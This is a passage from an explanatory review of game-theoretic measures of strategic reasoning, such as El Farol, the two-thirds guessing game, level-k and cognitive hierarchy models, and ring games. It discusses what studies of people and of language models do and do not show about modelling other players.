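In the equilibrium where all four agents behave alike, p ≈ 0.65, and they would overload the system in 56.8% of rounds.

| Four agents, two units | Overload rate |
|---|---|
| Fair coins | 31.25% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% |
| Equilibrium in which all agents behave alike | 56.8% |
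| Larger models | 72.5% |

The smaller models' rate is close to what ideally rational players would produce, but this doesn't show that the models reasoned their way to it. Agents that independently requested a unit 64% of the time out of habit would produce about the same rate. Requesting one 74% of the time would account for the larger models' result.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models did worse because they reasoned alike about the same recent history and so made their requests at the same time. But in the runs where all three agents had the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three agents that each independently requested a unit 80% of the time would cause an overload in 89.6% of rounds, nearly the same as the 89.0% for the optimists. The researchers warn that their correlation measure can miss similar behaviour among agents that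 nearly always request a unit. Even so, a tendency to request too often explains these runs at least as well as similar reasoning does.

### Good forecasters can collide

A group of excellent forecasters may do worse than a group that doesn't forecast at all. Suppose four identical models each correctly notice that the other three have been requesting a unit about half the time, and each concludes that it should request one. All four do, the system is overloaded and everyone loses. Each forecast was reasonable given the record, and failed only because the other models made the same one. Challet and Zhang saw something similar when they filled a minority game with copies of its best player and got "tremendous waste".

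Agents don't have to think exactly alike for this to matter. If each of N agents goes with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is:

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 customers each go to El Farol 60% of the time and choose independently, attendance typically deviates from 60 by about 5. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two customers' choices raises this to about 16.

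A forecaster who foresees the collision might choose at random, but a player can also do that without considering anyone else, as in hide-and-seek.

Conversely, a group can coordinate perfectly without forecasting. If 60 people always go to El Farol and 40 never do, every seat is taken every week. Duncan Whitehead showed in 2008 that agents that learn from rewards can sort themselves into regulars and stay-at-homes in much this way. So neither a full bar nor an overcrowded one shows whether the customers were modelling one another.

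### One tested model among programmed customers

A test of whether a model reasons about other agents should examine one model's choices and control those of all the other players. Neither of the two language-model studies ran the experiment proposed below.

The tested model joins 100 programmed customers at a bar with 60 seats. Forty of them always go, 20 never go and the other 40 are switchers, who go every second week. The customers' attendance therefore alternates between 40 and 80. The tested model's visit can't change whether the bar is crowded, and no other player reasons as it does, so acting on a correct forecast can't make it wrong. In each of many fresh runs, the model sees ten weeks of attendance and decides once whether to go.

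The first comparison is between true and scrambled histories. In half the runs, the experimenter shuffles the ten figures before showing them to the tested model, while the programmed customers behave as before. A player that followed a fixed habit or only counted how often the bar had been crowded would do equally well in both conditions. If the tested model chose correctly with the true history and at chance with the scrambled one, it must have used the order of the results.

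That wouldn't establish that the language model was reasoning about the customers. A minority-game player with a suitable response table would show the same drop, as would a program that continues any sequence of numbers. A harder sequence wouldn't solve the problem. Yeung and Zhang describe how minority-game players with a two-round memory tend to produce an eight-round cycle that they can't detect themselves. A language model that saw a longer record might predict the cycle, but it could do so from the attendance figures alone, without considering the customers who produced them.

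The second comparison changes the switchers' rule without changing the attendance record. In one version, they follow a timetable and go in even-numbered weeks. In the other, they read last week's attendance on a notice outside the bar and go if it was below 60. Both rules produce attendance of 40, 80, 40, 80 and so on. The experimenter tells the tested model which rule applies, then says that this week's notice is wrong and that the customers don't know it. The model sees both the true figure and the false one.

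| Switchers' rule | Last week 80, notice says 40 | Last week 40, notice says 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the timetable | 40 will come: go | 80 will come: stay at home |
| Believe the notice | 80 will come: stay at home | 40 will come: go |

A player that just continued the true sequence would be right only in the top row, and one that trusted the notice would be right only in the bottom row. Any fixed rule that ignored the description of the switchers, or used only that description, would be right in exactly two of the four cases. A model that was reliably right in all four must have combined the switchers' rule with the information they had.

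This would be good evidence of action forecasting, because neither reward learning nor a habit based on the attendance record could explain it. It would also be evidence of belief attribution if a programmed customer can be said to believe a notice. The experimenter could replace the customers with heating valves, some on a timer and some controlled by a faulty thermometer. If the tested model did equally well with the valves, it might be solving both versions as logic puzzles. Success would also not show whether the model could have discovered the switchers' rule for itself.

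The last comparison would replace the 40 switchers with copies of the tested model. The 40 regulars leave only 20 seats, so if every copy expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is overcrowded. If the model had been right in all four cases on its own, a likely cause of the overcrowding would be that the copies all made the same forecast, since a general inability to forecast couldn't explain it.

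## Estimating depth of reasoning with level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

A customer at El Farol who predicts the others' forecasts can do the opposite of what they do. If the others predict that too, the customer can think one step further. Economists call the number of such steps behind a choice its depth of reasoning. They often estimate it with a game in which each further step leads a player to choose a lower number.

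### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, also known as the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of that, 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 guesses 22.2. Each further step of this reasoning brings the guess closer to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

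A level-k model turns these steps into types of player. Level 0 doesn't reason about the others, and each higher level best-responds to the level just below. If p is the fraction in the rules and gₖ is the guess at level k, then:

g₀ = 50

gₖ = p × gₖ₋₁ = 50 × pᵏ

With p = 2/3, the guesses are 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. (The formula ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

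A level-2 player believes that everybody else is at level 1, which is odd for somebody who can also imagine level 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, each player expects a mixture of all the levels below its own. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = τᵏ e^(−τ) / k!

A player at level k has the right idea of how common the lower levels are relative to one another, but doesn't believe that anyone reasons as deeply as it does. Its guess is:

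gₖ = p × [f(0)g₀ + f(1)g₁ + … + f(k−1)gₖ₋₁] / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

If τ is 1.5, level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
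| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In this cognitive hierarchy, even the deepest reasoner never guesses below about 22.3, because it always assumes that some players are at levels 0 and 1. A guess of 23 counts as about two steps of reasoning in the level-k model but about four in the cognitive hierarchy model.

### From guesses to levels

Rosemarie Nagel ran the best-known experiment on this game in 1995. Her volunteers' first guesses averaged 36.7 when the target was two-thirds of the average. Camerer, Ho and Chong later found that an average level of about 1.5 fitted human play across many games.

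The simplest way to estimate τ is to match the average guess. An average level of about 1.1 produces an average guess of 36.7. But a few wild guesses can shift an average a long way, so researchers often use maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values that would make the whole set of guesses most probable. For the level-k model, they calculate the following sum for each guess x and multiply the results together:

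π₀h(x − g₀) + π₁h(x − g₁) + π₂h(x − g₂) + …

Here πₖ is the share of guesses that come from level k, and h gives the probability of an error of a particular size. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a level-1 player would guess 30 about 2.7 times as often as a level-2 player. If the standard deviation is 10, the ratio is only 1.3, so the noisier the players are, the less we can infer about their level from each guess. The cognitive hierarchy model needs fewer parameters, because τ alone determines all the shares.

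Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to guesses by people and by language models. For Nagel's two-thirds game, they estimate τ at 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 1.09. Choosing τ to match the average guess in the same game gives about 1.1, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Their estimates for people in other versions of the game run as high as 3.01. The often-cited τ of 1.5 is a rough average across games, so a language model that scores 2 in one game hasn't necessarily reasoned more deeply than people do.

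### Noise that passes for shallow reasoning

Suppose a player works out the level-2 guess of 22.2 in three runs out of five and picks a number at random in the other two. Its average guess is 0.6 × 22.2 + 0.4 × 50 = 33.3, which is the level-1 guess. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the player had taken one step of reasoning, when it took two steps in three of the runs and none in the other two.

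Quantal response models deal with this by treating noise as part of the choice. One of them is the logit rule mentioned earlier, in which the probability of action a is:

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / [sum of exp(λU(b)) over all available actions b]

U(a) is the payoff the player expects from action a, and λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. If one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, a player with λ = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a player with λ = 0.1 chooses it 52% of the time.

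Precision (λ) depends on the units of payoff, so it isn't a pure measure of ability. If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by 100 and the player behaves as before, the estimate of λ falls by a factor of 100. For a language model, the estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Lowering the temperature makes choices more consistent, just as a higher λ would, without any change in the model's reasoning.

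### The first estimates for language models

The 2024 estimates are out of date, but they show how much the prompt can contribute to measured depth. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to guess 0.8 of the average guess and estimated its depth at 0.25. They then wrote a program that asked GPT-4 what each opponent would choose, fed the answers back as predictions, and repeated the process before asking for a move. With the program's depth set to 3, GPT-4's measured depth rose to 1.89, close to the 1.91 of people who had played the game through financial newspapers.

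In this program, depth 1 means answering without anticipating others, so depth 3 means two rounds of anticipation. A measured depth near 2 is about what the procedure alone would produce. This model could use a forecast when prompted to make one, like GPT-4, which took turns only after Akata and colleagues made it predict its partner's move. The 0.25 is the better estimate of what the model did without being told to forecast.

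*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, which counts as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11.

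People typically choose 17, which is level 3. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each between February and April 2024, and the advanced ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly chose 20 or 19. GPT-3.5 instead gave answers at every level. Random choices can look like deep reasoning in this game, because a player who picks evenly from 11 to 20 averages 15.5, or level 4.5. GPT-3.5's spread of answers is therefore not evidence that it was the deepest reasoner of the group.

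The human figure also does not prove that people used three steps of reasoning. In the equilibrium of this game, players randomise over the numbers from 15 to 20, with an average of 16.75. A group that played this way would have an average level of 3.25, even if no player had counted any steps.

### Models trained to reason

Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three trained to work through a problem before answering. The groups of players were imaginary, and each model answered 100 times per version. These are the estimates of τ:

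| Player | 2/3 of the average, 11 players | 1/2 of the average, 11 players | 4/3 of the average, 11 players | 2/3 of the average, 2 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 |
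| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The reasoning models usually score higher, and o1-preview scores highest in nearly every version. But its most impressive figure, 7.09, is the weakest evidence that it was modelling the other player, because it comes from a two-player game, where the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 40, for example, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. A player that notices this can guess 0, which never loses, without predicting what the other player will do.

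*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Iuliia Alekseenko and others gave 16 versions of the guessing game to five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In the two-player version, the models chose low numbers, but none correctly identified 0 in their explanations as the choice that can't do worse than any other. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, well below the human average of 36.7.

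Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a cognitive hierarchy model with quantal responses to try to separate depth of reasoning from noise. They tested 22 models on 13 games, 30 times each. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led most of the games, but no model's estimated depth was consistently high. The estimate for o1-preview was 4.74 in a competitive game and 0.14 in a mixed-motive game like the prisoner's dilemma. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.08 in the same competitive game and 3.55 in a cooperation game.

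Part of the reason may be that their method ties precision to depth:

λₖ = γ × k

The parameter γ adjusts for the game, so within any one game a deeper player is always more consistent. A deep but erratic player will therefore tend to be scored as shallow. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response at every level above 0. How often a model defects can show how consistent or selfish it is, but not how many steps of reasoning it took. A model that cooperates out of kindness would get a low score for depth.

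The method also estimates both τ and γ separately for each game, from too little data. If a game offers only two actions and gives both players the same payoffs, 30 runs produce one proportion, which isn't enough to determine both parameters.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the version presented at NeurIPS, also examined the models' written reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't consistently lead to better decisions. Some models chose by forming beliefs about the opponent, while others looked for the action with the best worst-case outcome. The second approach doesn't require predicting what the opponent will do, but it can still lead to a choice that counts as deep reasoning.

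### A correction and a theory of fixed levels

In March 2026, a study of seven models reported precision estimates for several games, including a bluffing game in which each player sees a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), withdraws many of the results. The researchers had capped the length of the models' output, and Kimi K2 often reached the cap during its hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in the bluffing game, the software then recorded a claim of 1 by default, so the precision published for Kimi K2 measured that default.

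For the five models with usable answers, λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. But a single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as the quantal response model, so a habit of bluffing explains the choices at least as well as noisy calculation does. Even that habit may depend on the prompt. GPT-4o mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers when the prompt presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, and on 65% or more when it contained only a formal description or the bare payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate was near 59% with all three prompts.

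Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, goes further and proposes that a language model retrieves one level for a type of game and keeps it. The June 2026 paper tested Qwen 2.5, an older family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions generally guessed lower in the guessing game, with two exceptions. The 32-billion version answered 44.4 at every temperature. The 3-billion version guessed about 44.5 when Teo compressed its parameters to eight bits each, and about 0.9 at four bits. A guess of 0.9 corresponds to level 10, so the heavier compression would seem to have added nearly ten steps of reasoning to the same model.

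Teo's models played the guessing game only once, so their results don't show whether they keep the same level of reasoning over repeated play. The evidence for that part of the theory comes from a public goods game, in which four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds, while the language models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. The largest version gave more when the game had no fixed end, but usually kept giving in a round announced as the last.

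This suggests that the models weren't looking ahead round by round, but it is little evidence of their level of reasoning. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants only tokens should contribute nothing whatever the others do. The models may have contributed steadily because they were consistently generous.

Kader and Lee repeated the guessing game for ten rounds with feedback, and their models' guesses moved towards 0. This doesn't show that the models' reasoning got deeper, although it seems to contradict the idea of a fixed level. If every player starts at 50 and then copies the target announced after the previous round, the group's guesses will be 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, so the players will appear to climb one level per round without ever thinking about one another.

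### A remembered answer

The guessing game is famous enough that a language model could know both the equilibrium and the usual human guesses. Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the instructions of several games. The models generally recited them perfectly for classic games used to measure depth of reasoning, but couldn't for the 11–20 game, where they also reasoned less deeply than people.

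Changing the fraction gives a more direct test. When the target is 4/3 of the average, each step of the same reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7, then 88.9 and then the limit of 100. The models Kader and Lee tested answered questions about the rules correctly and could say what to guess when told the other guesses. Yet five of the six had an estimated depth of 0, and o1-preview's estimate fell from 4.42 to 0.95. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. That is plausible, but people also score close to 0 when the target is above the average, even though they haven't memorised published versions of the game.

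In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B tables of random payoffs for two players with opposite interests and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. The model had answered perfectly on textbook games, but on the random ones its best of four attempts came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the two-action score to 10%.

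The task required exact probabilities in a strict format, which could explain some of these failures. But a simple rule, choosing the action with the best worst case, succeeded in 72% of the two-action games. After training on solved games with two or three actions, the same model solved every two-action game and 61% of the five-action ones. Recall is therefore a good explanation of the original model's textbook scores. The low scores don't show that the original model can't predict what another player will do, though, because computing an equilibrium doesn't require predicting any particular player's choices.

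The best evidence against pure recall comes from another of Kader and Lee's experiments, based on two-person guessing games that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published in 2006. Each player has its own range and multiplier, and earns more the closer its guess is to its multiplier times the other player's guess. Suppose one player chooses from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and the other from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. If a level-0 player's guesses average the midpoint of its range, the first player guesses 0.5 × 300 = 150 at level 1. The second player's target at level 1 is 1.5 × 500 = 750, but the highest guess it can make is 500, so the first player guesses 0.5 × 500 = 250 at level 2.

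No well-known number solves all 16 games in the series. The estimates of τ were 2.84 for o1-preview, 1.94 for the reasoning version of Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, against 1.78 for people and 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash because they failed almost every question about the best response to a known guess. The reasoning models may have used a memorised method, but they still had to apply it to the other player's range and multiplier. This is reasonable evidence of action forecasting, and also of goal attribution if the models based their forecast on what the other player stood to gain.

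### A different idea of level 0

Every estimate of reasoning depth in the guessing game depends on what the player expects unthinking opponents to choose. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) uses messages between team-mates to identify this starting point. In its example messages, some players expect about 50 or 55, while others expect 60 or even 90. A team that starts at 60 and takes two steps of reasoning guesses 26.7. The standard scale, which starts at 50, puts that guess between levels 1 and 2, and it is also the level-2 guess in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5. A team that expects a mixture of 90s and 60s aims for a number between 40 and 60, which would look like no reasoning on the standard scale.

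The number 44.4, which Teo's largest model kept choosing, may be a case of this. It is level 0.3 on the standard scale, but it is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so a player that started from 100 would reach it in two steps. A player could also reach it by elimination. No target can exceed 66.7, and if everybody realises this and guesses no higher, no target can exceed 44.4. Or Qwen may just have learned the number from its training text, which would fit its giving the same answer at every temperature.

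The 11–20 game largely avoids the problem because 20 is a natural starting point. In the guessing game, an experimenter could state what the unthinking players do, for example that a computer draws their numbers evenly from 0 to 100.

### What the player thinks of the others

A player who could take five steps may stop after two because it expects everyone else to stop after one. This would have been about right against Nagel's volunteers, whose guesses averaged 36.7. Two-thirds of that average is 24.5, so a guess of 24 would have beaten a guess of 0. The model that averaged 2.80 in Alekseenko's experiment looks like the deepest reasoner of the five, but its forecast would have been the worst against those volunteers.

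A good reasoner can still misjudge the other players if the ones it sees are unrepresentative. In *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) model players who mostly notice others close to their own level, as they might on a leaderboard. If each further level of distance halves a player's visibility, everyone acts as though τ were twice its true value. With a true τ of 1.5, a level-2 player then believes that 75% of the others are at level 1, instead of 60%, and guesses 25 instead of 26.7, even though its ability hasn't changed. In the extreme case, players notice only the level just below their own, and the cognitive hierarchy model becomes the level-k model.

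A player who expects the opponent to reason deeply can also make a choice that looks shallow. In the 11–20 game, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose any number from 11 to 15 does best by asking for 20, because undercutting would earn at most 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 18 on average. GPT-4's requests for 20 might in principle have come from that belief, though nothing in the experiment suggests it.

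People's beliefs about an opponent depend on what kind of opponent it is. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played versions of the guessing game for a £3 prize. Someone who expects language models to be more rational than other people should guess lower against them, even if they can reason no more deeply than before. A language model's guesses may also depend on who it thinks it is playing, so an estimate of its depth of reasoning is hard to interpret unless the prompt makes clear who the other players are.

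Scoring a model by how often it wins avoids rewarding it for reasoning more deeply than its opponents. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models as recent as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro against records of real people playing the two-thirds game. A model that always answers 0 should do badly in early rounds, while one that anticipates human guesses should do well. But a model that recalls from accounts of Nagel's experiment that a guess in the low twenties tends to win should also do well. This shortcut would be much less useful if the records came from games with an unusual fraction and range whose results had never been published.

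## Games designed so that each depth of reasoning produces a different action

A guess of 23 in the guessing game may reflect two steps of reasoning or four, depending on how the player expects opponents who reason less deeply to guess. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) largely avoids this ambiguity by using ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and the action of the next player in the ring. The experimenter changes one player's payoffs and observes which of the others react.

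### A ring of three players

Suppose three players each choose left or right at the same time. Player 1 earns 10 points for matching player 2, player 2 earns 10 points for matching player 3, and neither earns anything for a mismatch. Player 3's payoff depends partly on player 1's choice, so the payoffs form a ring. But in the first of two games, left is dominant for player 3, meaning it earns more than right whatever the others choose. In the second game, right is dominant for player 3, and the other two players' payoffs stay the same.

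The tested player takes each position in both games and learns no results until the end.

| Position | Whose payoffs differ between the games | What a switch from left to right suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3 | Its own | It responds to its own payoffs |
| Player 2 | Player 3's | It expects player 3 to respond to player 3's payoffs |
| Player 1 | Player 3's | It expects player 2 to predict player 3's response |

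The tested player can switch as player 3 without thinking about anybody else. As player 2, it has the same payoffs in both games and gains from switching only if player 3 switches too. Switching as player 2 is therefore evidence of goal attribution, as it was for the seeker who heard about the hider's bonus.

Player 1 has a harder problem. Player 2 wants to match player 3 in both games, so player 1 can't predict player 2's action just from knowing what player 2 wants. Player 1 also has to work out what player 2 expects player 3 to do, which is belief attribution.

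A player who doesn't reason this far might choose left both times or right both times. Neither is a switch, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which action a level-0 player would prefer.

This version would be too easy for a language model, because the right answer is the same word in every position. A model that chose whichever word earned player 3 the most points would pass without reasoning about the other players. Kneeland's games had four players with three actions each, and the equilibrium actions for players 1 to 4 were a, b, a, a in the first game and c, a, b, c in the second. Only player 4, who had a dominant action, had different payoffs in the two games.

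### The exclusion restriction

Kneeland sorted people by their order of rationality. A player with first-order rationality best-responds to some belief about the others. A player with second-order rationality also believes that the others do this, and one with third-order rationality also believes that the others believe it. (Second-order rationality therefore requires only a first-order belief, in the numbering introduced earlier.)

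To state the exclusion restriction exactly, write h₀ for a player's own payoffs, h₁ for the payoffs of the player whose action affects them, h₂ for those of the next player along, and so on. The restriction, as Jin (2016) sets it out in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, is this:

A player with rationality of order k but not k + 1, where k is at least 1, chooses the same action in two games if h₀, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁ are the same in both.

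In the ring of three, only h₂ changes for player 1. If we assume that somebody who stops at second-order rationality will therefore make the same choice as player 1 in both games, a switch requires at least third-order rationality. The definitions don't imply this assumption about behaviour, because a second-order player has no firm view of what player 2 will do and could choose left in the first game and right in the second on a whim.

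Kneeland had 116 people play all four positions in both games, with new partners each time and no feedback. She found that 93% were rational and 71% also believed that others were. 44% showed third-order rationality, and 22% showed fourth-order rationality. A person with fourth-order rationality should choose the equilibrium action in all eight decisions. Someone choosing at random would have a 1 in 6,561 chance of doing so.

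A single switch is much weaker evidence. Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) lists individual choices, which show that 12 people switched to the equilibrium action as player 1 but made the same choice in both games as player 2. They presumably didn't expect player 2 to switch, since they didn't switch in that role themselves. Kneeland's method requires the easier switches as well as the harder one, so it put none of the 12 in the fourth order.

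### Other reasons to switch or stay put

People don't always obey the restriction. When Wooyoung Lim and Siyang Xiong had people play Kneeland's ring games more than once, up to 77% changed at least one action, according to *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2019). Nobody's payoffs had changed, so reasoning about a payoff change can't explain these switches.

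The choice of payoffs also affects the results. In Kneeland's first game, the equilibrium actions of players 1 to 3 were also the rows with the largest totals in their payoff tables, so people could have picked them for that reason alone. In her main experiment, 82.5% chose the equilibrium action as player 1 in the first game and only 41.3% did in the second. Jin removed this coincidence and still classified more than 40% of people as third-order or higher. But when Jin gave the equilibrium rows the lowest totals and included zeros in them, the share fell to 10%. Seventeen of the 96 people in those sessions tended to choose the equilibrium action if its row had no zero, and the row with the largest total if it did. They may have reasoned as deeply as anyone and then avoided an action that would pay nothing if somebody else made a mistake.

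Concern for others could make a player seem to reason more deeply than it does. Suppose that player 3 in the ring of three earns 2 extra points whenever player 1 matches its action. A kind player 1 who expects player 3 to switch from left to right has a reason to switch too, without considering what player 2 believes. Kindness can't explain a switch by player 2, whose choice affects only player 1, because player 1's payoffs haven't changed. An experimenter could remove this explanation for player 1's switch by instead giving player 3 the 2 extra points whenever player 1 goes left, so that kindness favours the same action in both games.

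A player might also solve the ring as a puzzle. It finds the table in which one row beats the others in every column, crosses out the other rows, and uses the remaining row to choose a row in the next table. This counts as other-modelling if the player treats the remaining row as a forecast of what another player will do, but it could follow the same routine without knowing that the tables belonged to players. To test for this, the experimenter could announce that a coin toss will decide player 3's action. Player 3's payoffs would then no longer matter to the others, and only a player following the routine would still switch actions when those payoffs changed.

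Mechanical play doesn't seem to inflate people's results. Cerigioni and colleagues found higher orders of rationality when they shuffled the actions in the tables between decisions than when they kept the order fixed. They suggest that unshuffled tables encouraged rules of thumb and that shuffling made people think harder.

### Does the ring give the answer away?

Cerigioni and colleagues have a different worry about ring games. Each table in a ring leads to exactly one other table, so the layout shows people which player to think about next. Someone who would never have thought about a third player's payoffs may do so because the chain leads to them.

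In their alternative, the e-ring game, two players each receive one or two messages. Player 2 receives either the same number as player 1 or one more. Each player knows only its own number, and its payoff table depends on that number. This gives four roles, as in Kneeland's ring, but two of them require the player to consider two possible opponents at once.

In the paper's example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and player 2 chooses a, b or c. With two messages, player 1 knows that player 2 also has two, and C is dominant. With two messages, player 2 can't tell whether player 1 has one or two. These are player 2's payoffs:

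| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 120 | 40 | 140 |
| Player 1 chooses C | 160 | 80 | 200 |

Player 2 should choose c unless player 1 is likely to choose A. In both of player 1's tables, A earns less than C whatever player 2 does, so player 2 can choose c by expecting either version of player 1 to avoid A. A player 1 who has one message must then consider both versions of player 2, while a player 2 who has one message knows that player 1 also has one. Cerigioni and colleagues prove that e-ring games are the simplest games that test four orders of rationality, check each lower order and don't lay out a single path.

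In Madrid, 229 engineering students played both kinds of game. Thirty-six of them had shown at most first-order rationality in a two-player game and in a guessing game with a target of one third of the average. The ring games classified six of the 36 as fourth-order, while the e-ring games classified none as fourth-order. That fits the idea that the ring prompts deeper reasoning, but the e-ring games were also harder to understand. Only 76% of all the students passed the e-ring comprehension test, against 95% for the ring games, although the e-ring test had more questions. Some students may have done worse in the e-ring games because they were confused, rather than because they lacked the hint that the ring provides.

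### Limited ability or low expectations

Someone who fails to switch as player 1 may be unable to think that far ahead, or may be able to but doubt that player 2 can. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* gives the example of Ann, whose past dealings with Bob may make her unwilling to believe that he is rational, so her choices could suggest shallow reasoning even if she reasons well.

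Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, tried to control what 293 students in Taiwan expected of their opponents by having them play against computers. The instructions said that the computers aimed to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant would try to do the same, and believed that every participant knew the computers' aim. In a second condition, the same students played against choices that other people had already made. The students' choices couldn't affect another person's earnings in either condition, which ruled out kindness as a motive.

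The students chose the equilibrium actions as players 1, 2 and 3 more often against robots than against recorded human choices, by 10 to 15 percentage points. As player 2, 37% chose them in both games against robots, compared with 23% against the recorded choices. Some students could evidently reason further than they did when they had doubts about the other players.

Failing against the robots is less conclusive. As player 1, 38% of the students chose the action with the best worst-case payoff in both games. They may have been unable to work out what the robots would do, or they may not have trusted the instructions enough to take a risk.

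Jin separated players' reasoning ability from their expectations about other players' reasoning by changing the order of play. Suppose players 1 and 3 in a three-player ring choose first, and player 2 sees both choices before making its own. Player 1 still has to work out what player 3 will do, how player 2 will respond and which action is best against that response. But player 1 no longer has to believe that player 2 can predict player 3, because player 2 sees player 3's choice. Someone who failed as player 1 in the simultaneous game only because they doubted player 2 could make that prediction should now succeed, while someone who can't manage the third step of reasoning should fail again.

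Jin tested 184 students on four-player versions of these games. Fifty of them took two steps of reasoning in the simultaneous games. Their play in the sequential games suggested that 21 had stopped there because of their expectations and 21 because of their ability, while eight fitted neither explanation. Of the 39 who took three steps, 20 seemed to have stopped because of expectations and 15 because of ability. The published version, Jin (2021), *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, concludes that ability limited more than half of the people at these two levels.

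An experimenter who wants to measure a language model's ability can likewise fix its expectations by describing how the opponent reasons.

### A different action for every level

Zhang and Sarkar did this in August 2026, in games that they designed to test up to ten steps of reasoning. They require each game to satisfy a condition that they call level-K distinguishability. Let a₀ be the action of a level-0 player, and let aₖ be the best response to aₖ₋₁. The condition is:

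aᵢ ≠ aⱼ whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K

To distinguish levels of reasoning up to K, a game must lead each level to choose a different action. The division game discussed earlier fails at K = 2, because level 2 claims the same amount as level 0. Every game with a finite number of actions fails for some K, since a game with 20 actions can't give 21 levels a different action each.

Zhang and Sarkar adapted three existing games and invented one, Ring 11–20. In the new game, five players sit in a ring and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player scores its chosen number, plus 10 points if that number is exactly 3 less than its left neighbour's and 3 points if it is exactly 7 more than its right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. A player at any higher level assumes that both neighbours are one level below it.

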